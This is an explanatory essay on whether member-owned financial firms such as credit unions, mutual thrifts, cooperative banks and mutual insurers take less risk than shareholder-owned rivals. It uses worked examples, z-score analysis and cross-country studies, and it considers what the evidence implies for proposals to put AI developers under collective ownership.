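# Risk-taking by member-owned and shareholder-owned firms, and what it implies for AI developers

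## Member-owned financial firms and how their risk is measured

A member-owned firm belongs to the people who use it, such as the depositors of a credit union or the policyholders of a mutual insurer. A shareholder-owned firm belongs to investors who hold transferable shares. Some people now propose that users, workers or communities should own AI companies, partly in the hope that such owners would be more cautious. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, suggest converting the core AI laboratories into collectively owned not-for-profits, and they list democratic ownership as an answer to the arms race between large technology companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* argues for co-ownership that would give the public a say over trade-offs between safety and innovation. Finance offers the best evidence on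 whether such owners would choose more caution, because the two kinds of ownership have competed longest there under similar rules.

There is very little evidence from AI itself. Schneider (2026), in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, describes a small member-governed cooperative that he started in the autumn of 2026. It reached 50 members in about a month, and its charter now lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. But it runs models that other organisations built, and it has never had to make a release decision (a developer's choice of whether, when and with what safeguards to put a new system into use). In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Scholz and Esposito point to other cooperatives that host servers, hold health data or label training material, and describe several as experimental and modest in scale. Their argument for shared ownership is mostly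 about power and working conditions.

Even in finance, member-owned and shareholder-owned firms do not always operate under similar rules. The rules match most closely for American thrifts, which are savings institutions that lend mainly on homes. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, note that mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts operate under the same regulations and differ only in governance and in the limits on mutuals' ability to raise outside capital. The match is looser between credit unions and banks because credit unions pay no federal tax and little state tax. If a credit union looks safer than a bank, its tax treatment may be part of the reason. Congress justified the exemption, in findings reproduced on GovInfo, by credit unions' member ownership, democratic operation and not-for-profit status.

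### Who owns, votes and profits

A deposit in an American credit union makes the depositor an owner, which is why the industry calls it a "share". The federal regulator, the NCUA, summarises the rules in its *Overview of Federal Credit Unions*. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much they have deposited. Members must have something in common, such as an employer, an association or a neighbourhood. They elect the board from among themselves, and all but one of the directors must serve unpaid. The credit union returns profits to members through lower fees, cheaper loans and better savings rates, or keeps them as capital.

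The mutual thrift began as a building club. According to the OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises federal thrifts, the members of the first one in 1831 pooled their savings to finance each other's homes. Over time the members came to be the depositors, who elect a board to run the institution. Voting rights vary more than the word "mutual" suggests. Balla and colleagues trace three arrangements:

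- Savings and loan associations traditionally gave one vote per deposit, so that larger savers had more say.
- The cooperative banks of Massachusetts and New Hampshire, which are thrifts despite their name, gave one vote per depositor.
- Mutual savings banks, which philanthropists founded to give working people a safe place to save, gave depositors no vote at all. The trustees chose their own successors, and the depositors had only a claim to the bank's earnings and to the proceeds if it closed.

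Few depositors who can vote do so. The OCC notes that members usually sign their votes over to the board by proxy, so managers answer to a board that holds the votes meant to control it. Mutuals still make up most of the shrunken thrift industry, accounting for 388 of the 547 thrifts open at the end of 2024.

Building societies are the British and Irish counterparts of the mutual thrift. Savers and mortgage borrowers are both members, generally with one vote each, and they benefit through the interest rates the society offers them.

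The usual member-owned financial firm in continental Europe is the cooperative bank. The IMF's *Cooperative Banking* (2007) traces it to the nineteenth century, when farmers and artisans could not get credit from ordinary banks, which had no good way to judge them or enforce small loans. Members buy shares that they can redeem at the bank but cannot sell to anyone else. Each member has one vote, and the rules often restrict how much profit the bank may pay out. Unlike credit unions, cooperative banks may also serve non-members (Hesse and Čihák, *Cooperative Banks and Financial Stability*, 2007). In 2007 they controlled nearly 60 percent of bank branches in France and about a quarter of the banking system's assets.

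Members of a cooperative bank gain mainly through better prices. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a customer would have been willing to pay for a service and what the customer pays. A borrower who would have accepted a rate of 7 percent and pays 5 percent has a surplus of two percentage points, which does not appear as profit in the bank's accounts. This makes profit harder to interpret, because a cooperative bank with low profits may be badly run or may have given its members better prices.

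A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who vote for its directors and receive any surplus as dividends on their policies or as lower premiums. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, includes a suggestion that AI developers form a mutual insurer and use it to police each other and set minimum safety standards for the industry. The developers would be the insurer's members, but each could remain shareholder-owned. Transferring ownership of a developer to its users is a different proposal, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

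### How they differ from shareholder-owned rivals

An investor who dislikes how a listed bank is run can sell their shares at the market price, and one who wants more influence can buy more votes. A bidder can buy enough votes to replace the managers. A member of a mutual has none of these options. Members who close their accounts get back the deposit, or the face value of the share, but none of what the firm has accumulated. A mutual also cannot pay its managers in stock or options.

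Mutuals also find it harder to raise capital, the firm's own funds that absorb losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. A shareholder-owned bank can issue new shares when its capital runs low. A mutual has traditionally had to build capital from retained earnings, which is slow in good years and close to impossible in bad ones. Hesse and Čihák cite the Swedish cooperative banks, which gave up their cooperative form after the crisis of the early 1990s, largely because they needed to restore capital. Since 1987, American mutual thrifts have been able to raise some capital from investors by placing themselves under a mutual holding company and selling a minority stake. In the sample that Balla and colleagues studied, 67 thrifts had done so by 2006.

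Because capital is hard to replace, mutual thrifts tend to hold more of it than their shareholder-owned rivals, but the European cooperative banks, which are also member-owned, held less than commercial banks. No one in particular owns the capital a member-owned firm accumulates. The IMF article likens it to a foundation's endowment, in that current members may use it on the understanding that they will add to it and pass it on.

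Many local cooperatives and credit unions jointly own a central institution, which invests their spare funds and provides services that would be too expensive for each to run alone. Some of these networks also rescue members in trouble, and a few are integrated tightly enough to amount to a single banking group. Local managers are in an awkward position because they are supposed to oversee a central institution on which their own success depends.

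Conversion, or demutualisation, is the change from member ownership to shareholder ownership. In the United States it is a regulated procedure, covered by the OCC's *Mutual to Stock Conversions Booklet*. Alliance & Leicester, a British building society, converted and listed its shares in 1997, and First National, an Irish building society, did so in 1998.

### Measures of risk

Researchers who compare the two kinds of firm rely mostly on four measures.

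The failure rate is the share of firms that fail within a set period. Balla and colleagues, for example, take thrifts that were open at the end of 2006 and count how many failed between 2007 and 2013. This is the simplest measure and the hardest to dispute, but failures are so rare outside a crisis that a study of quiet years will find almost none, whatever risks the firms took. A reckless lender also counts as a success if its local economy does well, which is why Balla and colleagues adjust for the size of local economic shocks.

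Loan losses are the loans that a lender has written off or expects to write off, usually measured as a share of all its loans. They show up sooner than firm failures and in far more firms, but they still lag the decision to lend by years. A fast-growing lender can look healthy for a long time because most of its loans are too new to have gone bad. Loan losses also depend on who the borrowers are. A credit union that lends only to the employees of one factory may be careful and still lose heavily if the factory closes.

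Profit variability is the standard deviation, or typical swing, of a firm's annual return on its assets. A low figure can mean that the firm makes safe loans. In a member-owned firm, it can also mean that managers smooth profits by giving customers generous rates in good years and keeping more of the margin in poor ones.

The z-score combines this variability with profits and capital. Hesse and Čihák use the standard form:

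z = (k + m)/s

Here k is capital and m is the average return, both as a percentage of assets, and s is the standard deviation of that return. A bank uses up its capital when its return falls to −k, which is k + m below its average. Dividing k + m by s expresses that distance in standard deviations, so a higher score means a safer bank.

Two invented banks show how it works.

| | Capital (k) | Average return (m) | Standard deviation (s) | z-score |
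|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Bank B | 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 32 |

Bank A's return would have to fall nine points, from a gain of 1 percent to a loss of 8 percent, to wipe out its capital. That is 18 times its usual swing of half a point. Bank B has less capital and less profit, so a fall of only 6.4 points would wipe out its capital, but its returns vary so little that this is 32 times its usual swing. Bank B therefore scores as the safer bank. If its returns varied as much as Bank A's, its score would drop to 12.8 and the ranking would reverse.

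The result therefore depends heavily on s, which is the least reliable of the three numbers. Hesse and Čihák's data run from 1994 to 2004, which gives at most eleven annual returns for any one bank. If those years don't include a bad one, the estimate of s will be too low and the bank will look safer than it is.

It would also be a mistake to convert a z-score directly into a probability of failure, because that assumes returns follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a fall of 18 standard deviations would essentially never happen, yet banks fail much more often than that. Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't require a normal distribution, puts the chance of a fall of at least z standard deviations at no more than 1/z², or about 0.3 percent for Bank A and 0.1 percent for Bank B. Even this limit holds only if the averages and standard deviations in the formula are the true ones.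 The score is more useful for ranking banks than for predicting how many will fail. As a rough guide to scale, a World Bank series published in the Federal Reserve's FRED database as *Bank Z-Score for World* stood at about 11 from 2011 to 2015.

The formula rewards profit, which cooperatives do not try to maximise. Hesse and Čihák argue that it is still fair to them, because every bank becomes insolvent by running out of capital, and a bank content with low returns can make up for them by holding more capital. That seems right for m, but it does not settle how to interpret a low s. A bank's s can be low because it takes few risks or because its customers absorb them through worse rates in bad years, and the score is no help in telling which. A bank with a low s may therefore be less likely to fail without having been cautious.

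### Own failure and harm to outsiders

All four measures concern what happens to the firm itself. *Beyond the Z‐score* criticises the z-score for capturing only the risk of insolvency and overlooking credit, market and operational risks, which affect the score only once they have changed profits or capital. CORE Econ's *Characteristics of banking systems around the world* adds that the z-score ignores the connections between banks, which can spread one bank's trouble to another.

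When a bank fails, people other than its owners bear much of the loss. With deposit insurance, a guarantee to repay depositors up to a limit, the insurer bears most of the cost. This allows risk-shifting, in which the owners take the gains from a gamble and others share the losses. Still, the insurer and the depositors have dealings with the bank, and an insurer can examine it and set conditions.

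Outsiders are people whom a firm's decision can harm although they neither own the firm nor deal with it. A firm can be very careful about its own survival and still be careless about their safety, because harming them need not threaten the firm. A bank may lend to a factory that poisons a river and still be repaid on time with interest. The bank records no loss on the loan, and its z-score, if anything, improves. An AI developer may report record revenue in the same quarter that a stranger uses its system to break into a hospital's computers. A firm can also fail without harming outsiders, as when a start-up goes bankrupt and hurts only its backers.

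Nearly all the financial studies of ownership measure the firm's risk of its own failure. Hesse and Čihák also test whether the presence of cooperative banks makes other banks less stable, but they still measure only the solvency of banks. The gap between risk to the firm and risk to others is much wider for AI. O'Neill and colleagues observe that all of humanity has a stake in the technology, not just the employees of particular companies, so they also see a strong case for national or international control. Any membership smaller than all of humanity would deny a vote to some of the people at risk.

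## Why ownership might change how much risk a firm takes

Ownership could affect risk through the owners, who share the gains and losses, or through the managers, who make most of the decisions. It could also affect risk through capital, since a firm that cannot issue shares has reason to hold more capital. Or ownership may have no effect, and cautious businesses may be more likely to end up member-owned. The conditions under which member-owned firms would stop being more cautious differ between these explanations.

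### Who gains from a gamble

A lender's depositors hold a fixed claim, the right to a set amount. Its owners hold the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after the lender has paid all fixed claims. Suppose a hypothetical lender has assets of 100, deposits of 95 and capital of 5. A safe plan would turn the assets into 102. A gamble would turn them into either 120 or 80, with equal probability.

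| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors | 95 | 95 | 80 | 87.5 |
| Shareholders | 7 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Total | 102 | 120 | 80 | 100 |

The gamble is a bad one, since it yields 100 on average against 102. Shareholders would take it anyway, because it raises their expected payoff from 7 to 12.5. This is called risk-shifting, because depositors bear 15 of the 20 lost if the gamble fails, while shareholders keep the whole gain if it succeeds.

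Suppose the depositors are members who also hold the residual claim. They receive everything the lender ends up with, so they compare 102 with 100 and choose the safe plan. Rasmusen (1988), in *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*, credits David Mayers and Clifford Smith with this argument about insurers, whose policyholders are in much the same position as depositors. Only one class of people funds a mutual, so no separate group of owners can profit at their expense.

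The temptation to gamble can also hurt shareholders. If depositors foresee the gamble, they will demand a promise of 110 instead of 95, because they will receive either 110 or 80 with equal odds, which averages 95. Shareholders then get 10 half the time, or 5 on average, compared with 7 from the safe plan. They would do better to promise caution, but depositors have little reason to believe them, because shareholders would gain by breaking the promise once they had the money. The temptation disappears when the same people are both depositors and owners.

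Deposit insurance restores the incentive to gamble. If the gamble fails, members get 95, of which 80 comes from the lender and 15 from the insurer. If it succeeds, they get 120. Their average is 107.5, against 102 from the safe plan, so they expect to gain 5.5 by gambling, exactly as much as shareholders would. The insurer expects to lose 7.5. Giving the same people both the depositors' and the owners' claims therefore doesn't remove the incentive to gamble when somebody else pays for failure, unless the insurer charges riskier lenders enough to cancel the gain.

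Members may receive only part of the residual, because a mutual often keeps its profits. If a tenth of it reaches them, they still gain from the gamble, but only 0.55 rather than 5.5. If the business is valuable enough that failure would also cost its owners future profits worth more than 11, members and shareholders alike would choose the safe plan, because an even chance of losing those profits would outweigh the 5.5. Balla and colleagues credit Keeley (1990) with the general point that owners gamble less when they have more to lose from failure.

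Rasmusen raises a different objection to the joined-claims argument, which is that it explains why depositors would own the bank but not why they would leave its managers so free of control. If only the owners' incentives mattered, a depositor-owned bank could allow takeovers and contested elections and avoid the cost of slack management. Depositors also differ in how much risk they want. A faction that won control could change the bank's loans and investments to suit itself, and small savers might not notice until too late.

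### Managers with a job to lose

Members of a mutual have little control over the people who run it. Rasmusen cites a 1937 study of eleven large mutual insurers in which the share of policyholders voting ranged from 0.02 to 2.5 percent. Prudential had 18,704,879 policyholders in 1968, and 593 of them voted. In a 1958 case, a member of a savings and loan association asked for a list of the other members shortly before the annual meeting. When the association refused and ended his membership by refunding his deposit, he sued and lost.

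Rasmusen admits that turnout would probably be low in an uncontested shareholder vote too. But the threat of a takeover puts pressure on a listed company's managers even if no bidder ever appears.

In the invented lender, suppose that the manager's job is worth 2 more than the next-best job available. The gamble carries an even chance of losing that job, an expected loss of 1. A manager with no share in the profits gets nothing in return and so refuses the gamble, whether or not the deposits are insured. Shareholders who want the gamble can pay the manager partly in shares, which a mutual can't do because it has none. A tenth of the residual would add only 0.55 to the manager's expected pay, but a fifth would add 1.1, enough to change the decision.

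Rasmusen uses this to explain why savers chose mutuals. In his numerical example, a bank manager chooses among three projects, whose returns he gives per unit invested.

| Project | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Risky | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Bad | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

In Rasmusen's example, depositors put in 20 and want no risk. The manager earns a wage of 5 percent of the sum invested. In a mutual, the manager also takes 0.5 in perks, defined as everything a manager gets above the market wage. The threat of legal action keeps the perks from going higher.

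If depositors can see which project a bank has chosen, the shareholder-owned bank wins. Its shareholders put up capital of 12, pick the risky project and can pay depositors 24 even if it fails. The mutual's manager picks the safe project, which returns 24. After the wage and the perks, 22.5 is left for depositors. (Rasmusen prints 21.5, which would follow from a return of 1.15 rather than the 1.2 he lists. The ranking is the same either way.)

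The ranking reverses if depositors have to hand over their money before the bank chooses a project. Suppose shareholders have no capital of their own in the bank and promise depositors the risky project's payout, which is 33 if it succeeds and 15 if it fails. They can then switch to the bad project, which pays 35 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, an average of 18. If it succeeds, they keep 2 after paying depositors, and if it fails, they declare bankruptcy. Depositors know this, so they can believe only an offer of the bad project's payout. The mutual can still credibly offer 22.5 for certain, because its manager wants to protect the perks of the job and can't collect the extra profit if a gamble succeeds.

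On this account, caution is a by-product of weak owner control, and the manager need not care about depositors. Rasmusen says an altruist who likes high-yield, high-risk securities would serve depositors worse than a scoundrel who is afraid of risk. He compares the manager's perks to the high wages that Adam Smith noticed among goldsmiths, who had to be trustworthy because they handled precious materials.

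Depositors pay for this safety through higher costs. Besides high salaries, managers can take perks such as easy hours, jobs for relatives and loans to friends, many of which cost the bank more than they are worth to the manager. An incompetent manager can't sell the job and may pass it on to a friend. *Does Ownership Affect Bank Profitability* also concludes that mutuals should have higher expenses, because managers with no stake in the firm's net worth can take its profits only through salaries and perks.

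The evidence on cost is less consistent. Balla and colleagues cite two studies by Mester. One found signs of inefficiency at mutual savings and loans in California in 1982. The other used data from 1991, after a decade of deregulation, and found that the shareholder-owned ones were less efficient on average. If mutuals were cautious without being wasteful, perks would be a poor explanation of their caution.

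Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, take a more favourable view of how mutuals are governed. They group mutuals with partnerships, nonprofits and other organisations in which the people who bear the risk do not make the decisions. They argue that such organisations survive partly because some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. If they are right, the managers of a mutual with a good board would have less control over it than Rasmusen supposes. The mutual might also be less cautious, if the board pressed its managers to earn more.

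Deposit insurance affects this argument differently from the one about joined claims. The manager still loses the job if the bank fails and so still has a reason to be cautious, but depositors no longer have a reason to pay for that caution. Rasmusen concludes that insured mutuals would have died out in the long run if insurance and interest-rate ceilings had been the only regulation. He thinks tax advantages and limits on new competitors kept them going.

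*Mutual Fund Banking* summarizes Rasmusen's evidence that, before deposit insurance, mutual banks sometimes held more than 80 percent of time deposits and failed significantly less often than shareholder-owned banks. This evidence fits both his theory and the joined-claims explanation, in which mutuals take less risk because their owners are also their depositors and have their own savings at stake. Only comparing the banks under deposit insurance, which protects those savings, can separate the two explanations.

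### Capital that is hard to replace

More capital lets a lender absorb larger losses, and it can also make the owners prefer less risk. If the invented lender had capital of 20 and deposits of 80, shareholders would bear the whole loss from a failed gamble. They would expect 20 from gambling and 22 from the safe plan, so they would choose the safe plan. Their preference switches at capital of 16, where they would expect 18 from either plan.

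It is less clear whether the larger buffers that mutual thrifts tend to keep have the same effect on their choice of loans. Shareholders protect capital because they own it, but a mutual's accumulated capital belongs to no particular member. The manager still has a reason to protect it, because it keeps the job safe and the perks going through a bad year. Rasmusen reasons that a manager who keeps reserves for protection will not want to risk them to build larger ones. So a mutual's capital may explain why it can survive losses, while its manager's incentives may explain which loans it chooses.

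Laux and Muermann (2007) find in *Mutual versus Stock Insurers* that a mutual insurer can end up with more capital than a stock insurer because it is better at raising it, even though it has no shares to sell.

In this model, a shareholder-owned insurer raises capital from investors and then sells policies. If claims are low, the shareholders keep the surplus. If claims exceed premiums plus capital, policyholders are not paid in full. Without shareholders' capital, policyholders would bear the shortfall in bad years and get nothing back in good ones, so no positive premium could be fair to them. A mutual raises its capital through premiums. A member who pays more than the expected claims owns a share of any surplus, so a high premium is not unfair.

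Laux and Muermann then let managers waste or pocket a fraction α of the surplus, the same fraction in both kinds of firm. Write C for the capital that shareholders put in and S for the expected surplus, which is what remains of capital and premiums after claims, counted as zero if the insurer fails. Shareholders will invest only if they expect their money back:

(1 − α)S = C

This holds as an equality because competition leaves them no extra profit. If α is 10 percent and C is 100, S must be 111.1, so premiums must exceed expected claim payments by 11.1. Once the capital is in the firm, though, shareholders cannot recover it in full. If they sold no policies and took their money out, the manager's share would leave them with 90. They will therefore go on selling policies as long as

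(1 − α)S ≥ (1 − α)C

An expected surplus of 100 satisfies this condition, so customers with enough bargaining power can push premiums down until the 11.1 is gone. Shareholders foresee the lower premiums and invest less capital at the start.

Policyholders would be better off if they all paid in a little more, since the insurer would then be less likely to fail. But each would rather let the others pay, because the extra capital protects everyone whether or not they contributed. A mutual solves this free-rider problem by requiring everyone who buys its insurance to help fund it.

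The result depends on who has bargaining power. If shareholders have enough, their insurer can end up with too much capital rather than too little. The two kinds of insurer hold the same capital if managers take nothing, because shareholders can then withdraw without loss, or if managers take everything, because ownership is then worthless. Laux and Muermann also acknowledge that investors may be better able than policyholders to spread their risks. They expect mutuals to do best after a disaster in a country with weak stock markets, and cite the New York fire of 1835, which wiped out most shareholder-owned insurers and prompted people to form mutual ones.

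This is consistent with the difficulty mutual banks have in raising capital. An insurance premium can cover expected claims and leave some money over as capital. A bank owes depositors all the money they deposit, so new deposits add no capital and reduce the bank's capital relative to its size. Member shares in a cooperative bank are more like the premiums Laux and Muermann describe, if the bank requires every customer to buy them and the shares absorb losses.

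### Why member ownership could mean more risk

A mutual has no shareholders to demand a dividend when it holds more money than it needs, so its managers can easily spend the excess on opening branches or entering a business they don't understand. Politicians may also want the money. In 1852 the lower house of New York's legislature approved a plan that would in practice have seized savings banks' reserves, although it never became law. Rasmusen recounts that the Bank for Savings, whose reserves stood at 12.5 percent, responded by paying extra dividends to its depositors. The threat made the bank less safe by giving it a reason to reduce its reserves.

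Balla and colleagues list empire-building as one way managers' interests can differ from owners'. A manager who can't profit from a rising share price may still enjoy running a larger firm. Laux and Muermann find that managers of mutual insurers generally have a stronger incentive to sell more policies than managers of shareholder-owned insurers do, but in their model this growth makes a mutual safer. Suppose each customer's loss averages 100, with a standard deviation of 100, and a mutual charges 110. With 100 customers, the chance that claims exceed its funds is about 16 percent, using the normal approximation. With 400 customers it is about 2 percent, because each customer adds 10 of capital and high and low losses partly cancel out. A shareholder-owned insurer that charges 100 and starts with capital of 1,000 has the same 16 percent risk with 100 customers. With 400, its risk rises to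 about 31 percent, because the same capital must cover four times as many policies.

That depends on one customer's loss being independent of another's. House fires in different towns are nearly independent, but loans to property developers in one region are likely to go bad together. A mutual lender that grew quickly by making such loans would add to its potential losses without gaining new capital to cover them.

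Weak oversight can also expose a firm to risks that nobody chose, because a timid manager who avoids every obvious gamble may still lose a great deal through incompetence or favouritism. Rasmusen mentions legal actions in which savings and loan managers were accused of hiring inexperienced relatives, steering business to an insurance company they ran and accepting payments from borrowers in return for loans.

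Outsiders are also less likely to notice the risks a mutual takes. Analysts have a reason to study a listed bank because its shares are traded, and their doubts affect the share price. A mutual's members have to rely on the accounts its managers prepare. Uninsured depositors might withdraw their money when they hear bad news, but insured depositors have little reason to follow the news.

Fear of losing the job makes a manager cautious only while the job is likely to last. If the invented lender has already lost so much that the safe plan would end in failure, the manager can keep the job only by gambling. Weak member control, which otherwise favors caution, then allows more risk, because only the regulator is in a position to stop the gamble. Managers of a failing shareholder-owned bank face the same temptation. A mutual's caution may therefore be least dependable when the mutual is close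 to failure, which is when that caution matters most to its deposit insurer.

### When the business explains the ownership

All of this assumes that ownership affects how much risk a firm takes. Selection would reverse the order, because a firm's line of business would affect who owns it. Henry Hansmann (*The Organization of Insurance Companies*, 1985) and others argue that the mutual form survives in businesses that suit it, such as life insurance. A life insurance policy may run for decades, and a customer who has paid premiums for years cannot easily leave if the company starts taking more risks. Customers therefore have good reason to own a life insurer, and less reason to own a company that sells them cover for a year at a time.

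Fama and Jensen also argue that competition determines which forms of organisation survive in each business. A mutual cannot pay its managers in shares, and they do not face the threat of a takeover, so mutuals should do best where managers need little discretion. Lending on ordinary homes is easier to supervise than lending to developers. If mutuals are common in home lending and rare in developer lending, they will fail less often than shareholder-owned firms even if ownership has no effect on anyone's decisions.

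People also choose which kind of firm to use or work for. Cautious savers may prefer a mutual, and an ambitious banker will probably look for a job that pays in shares. A mutual planning to expand quickly may convert to shareholder ownership to raise capital, leaving the slower-growing firms as mutuals. Takeovers remove other firms from the comparison. Balla and colleagues tracked 1,344 thrifts from the end of 2001, and 221 were gone five years later. Most of those 221 were shareholder-owned, and most had been acquired. A study of only the thrifts that remained would miss whatever risks the others had taken.

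Adjusting for a firm's size, location and mix of loans may remove part of the ownership effect that researchers want to measure. If ownership makes a thrift avoid construction loans, comparing only thrifts with equal amounts of construction lending will hide that effect. But if the founders chose mutual ownership because they never meant to make such loans, researchers who don't adjust for loan mix will wrongly attribute the difference to ownership.

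Law sometimes determines a firm's ownership for reasons that have little to do with its appetite for risk. Laux and Muermann cite Zanjani's finding that, between 1900 and 1949, people set up mutual insurers in states that required little initial capital of mutuals and much more of shareholder-owned insurers. A difference in risk that resulted from such rules would be harder to attribute to selection, although states with different rules may have differed in other ways.

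### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations all fit a lower failure rate among mutuals, but they make different predictions about what happens when something other than the failure rate changes.

| Explanation | Revealing change | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Joined claims | Customers gain full insurance against the firm's failure | The difference in risk between the two kinds of firm disappears |
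| Managers' incentives | A mutual starts paying its managers according to profit | It takes more risk, even if its members, insurance and capital stay the same |
| Capital | A mutual gains an easy way to raise capital | Its buffer shrinks, and it becomes no safer than a rival with equal capital |
| Selection | A firm changes owners for reasons unrelated to its plans | Its risk stays the same |

Real changes in ownership usually alter more than one thing at once. The American mutual holding company lets members keep control while investors buy a minority stake, but it also lets the firm pay its managers in shares, as Balla and colleagues note. If the firm's risk rose, either the easier access to capital or the new form of pay could be responsible. To test the capital explanation, a researcher would need to separate the firms that sold shares only to outside investors from those that also gave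 shares to managers.

Selection could also explain a rise in risk after a mutual becomes shareholder-owned. The managers may have converted the firm because they already planned to expand. The timing of the conversion helps show whether ownership caused the rise only if something other than those plans, such as a change in the law, determined when the firm could convert.

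## Comparisons of cooperative and commercial banks across countries

Most international research on ownership and bank risk compares cooperative banks with commercial banks, which investors generally own. The cooperatives usually have higher z-scores, mainly because their profits vary less from year to year. A bank can reduce that variation without making safer loans.

Hesse and Čihák made the broadest comparison, using accounts from 1994 to 2004 for 16,577 banks in 29 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. The sample included 11,090 commercial banks, 3,072 cooperatives and 2,415 savings banks. Local governments or foundations control many of the savings banks.

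| | Cooperative | Commercial | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average z-score | 56.9 | 46.5 | 55.4 |
| Capital (% of assets) | 6.84 | 11.21 | 7.99 |
| Return (% of assets) | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of return (points) | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The cooperatives had much less capital than the commercial banks and earned less than half as much on their assets, both of which lower a z-score. Their z-scores were still higher because their returns varied less than half as much.

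The published scores cannot be recomputed from the averages in the other rows, which give about 19 for commercial banks and 23 for cooperatives when put into the formula. Hesse and Čihák scored each bank separately and then averaged the scores, and a bank whose returns hardly vary gets an enormous score that pulls up the average. Before they removed the top and bottom 1 percent, scores ranged from −81 to 14,811. The cooperatives' lead doesn't depend only on such extremes. About 10 percent of their observations scored below 10, compared with 14 percent for commercial banks.

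The savings banks scored almost as well as the cooperatives, although their customers generally don't own them. Depositors also being owners therefore can't be the whole explanation for steady returns. Other possible explanations are that neither kind of bank has shareholders pressing for profit and that both specialise in ordinary local lending.

The gap also varied widely between countries. German cooperatives averaged 78.8 against 37.3 for commercial banks, while in Austria the figures were 34.3 and 33.8. Italian cooperatives had more capital, higher returns and steadier profits than commercial banks. Japanese cooperatives had slightly more variable returns than commercial banks and scored higher only because they held more capital and lost less money.

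### Steadier profits or safer loans

Hesse and Čihák think cooperative banks are steadier because their customers can absorb part of the losses in bad years. The banks give up profit in normal years to offer customers better terms, such as cheaper loans. In bad years, they can make those terms less generous, which reduces the loss to the bank's capital.

An invented example shows how much this could affect the score. A commercial bank and a cooperative make identical loans and suffer identical losses. Both have capital of 7 percent of assets, and good and bad years are equally likely. The cooperative gives its customers better terms worth 0.8 percent of assets in a good year and 0.2 percent in a bad one.

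| | Profit in a good year | Profit in a bad year | Average | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial bank | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 13.2 |
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 24.7 |

The cooperative's loans are exactly as risky as the commercial bank's, but its score is nearly twice as high because its members pay more when times are hard.

This cushion protects the cooperative in an ordinary bad year, but it is small compared with capital. If a disaster left the commercial bank with a loss of 7.5 percent of assets, the bank would fail. The cooperative would fail too, even if it withdrew every discount, unless it could charge its customers more than the market rate. Hesse and Čihák add that a bank needs time to recover money from customers. For example, a lender with many fixed-rate mortgages can raise rates only on new loans.

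Hesse and Čihák couldn't observe how much customers gained, so they inferred from the pattern of profits that these gains served as a cushion. They estimated loan rates by dividing interest income by total loans, which gave 9.4 percent for cooperatives and 13.2 percent for commercial banks. Deposit rates did not differ significantly. The lower loan rates fit their explanation, but cooperatives may have charged less because their borrowers were safer. An eleven-year average also can't show whether cooperatives raised their rates when conditions worsened, which is what their explanation depends on most.

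Loan losses are better evidence of caution than steady profits are. *Performance Comparison of European Cooperative and Commercial Banks* (Kuc and Teplý, 2019) summarises a study by Iannotta and colleagues of 181 large European banks between 1999 and 2004. Cooperatives set aside less money for bad loans relative to their lending and had steadier returns, but their z-scores, the usual measure of bank stability, were not significantly different from those of commercial banks. This suggests that some cooperatives lent more safely, although the difference did not show up in their z-scores.

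### Large banks and weak banks

Cooperatives are usually smaller than commercial banks and do more ordinary lending, so Hesse and Čihák also compared the two after adjusting for size, costs, loans, sources of income and economic conditions. The cooperatives kept a significant lead in the full sample and a much larger one in the euro area.

The result was different for banks with more than $1 billion in assets. Cooperatives still had the higher unadjusted average, 46.6 against 29.6. But after adjustment, the estimate for the whole OECD sample put commercial banks 2.5 points ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant. A method that gives less weight to unusual banks put commercial banks 4 points ahead, which was significant.

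Both estimates are for a limiting case where cooperatives have no market share and banks earn all their income from one kind of business. As the cooperatives' share grew, large commercial banks did worse by comparison, and in the euro area they did much worse. A large cooperative's advantage seems to depend on the banking system around it, so these results do not support a general claim that cooperative ownership makes a large bank safer.

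Cooperatives also had a smaller advantage among weak banks. The estimated gap was about 1 point at the 25th percentile of z-scores in the full sample, again in the limiting case, compared with almost 7 points at the 75th percentile. Much of the cooperatives' lead was therefore among banks already far from failure, where a few extra points make little practical difference.

Negative scores were slightly more common among cooperative banks, at about 0.62 percent of observations, than among commercial banks, at 0.37 percent. A score is negative when a bank's capital and average return add up to less than zero. Both shares are tiny, and Hesse and Čihák warn that some extreme observations may be errors in the data. Still, a group of banks can have a higher average score and also a slightly larger share of banks in very serious trouble.

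### The 2008 crisis and the years after it

Hesse and Čihák's data stop four years before the worst of the financial crisis. Most studies that include the crisis also favour cooperatives. *Investigating Diversity in the Banking Sector in Europe* (Ayadi, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2010) covered 2000 to 2008 and had support from the European Association of Co-operative Banks, the industry's lobby. According to Kuc and Teplý, it found cooperatives less likely to become insolvent in five of seven countries and no significant difference in the other two. Kuc and Teplý also summarise Köhler's study of fifteen European Union countries from 2000 to 2009, which found no significant difference in z-scores.

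*Cooperative versus Conventional (Joint-Stock) Banking In Europe* (Jaeger, Lemzeri and Ory, 2016) follows 47 large banking groups in Europe and Canada from 2005 to 2011. Eighteen were cooperative and the rest were joint-stock (shareholder-owned). In 2006 the cooperative groups had an average z-score of 38.5 and the joint-stock groups 19.4. By the end of 2008, scores had fallen by an average of 9.1 percent at the cooperative groups and 24.6 percent at the joint-stock groups.

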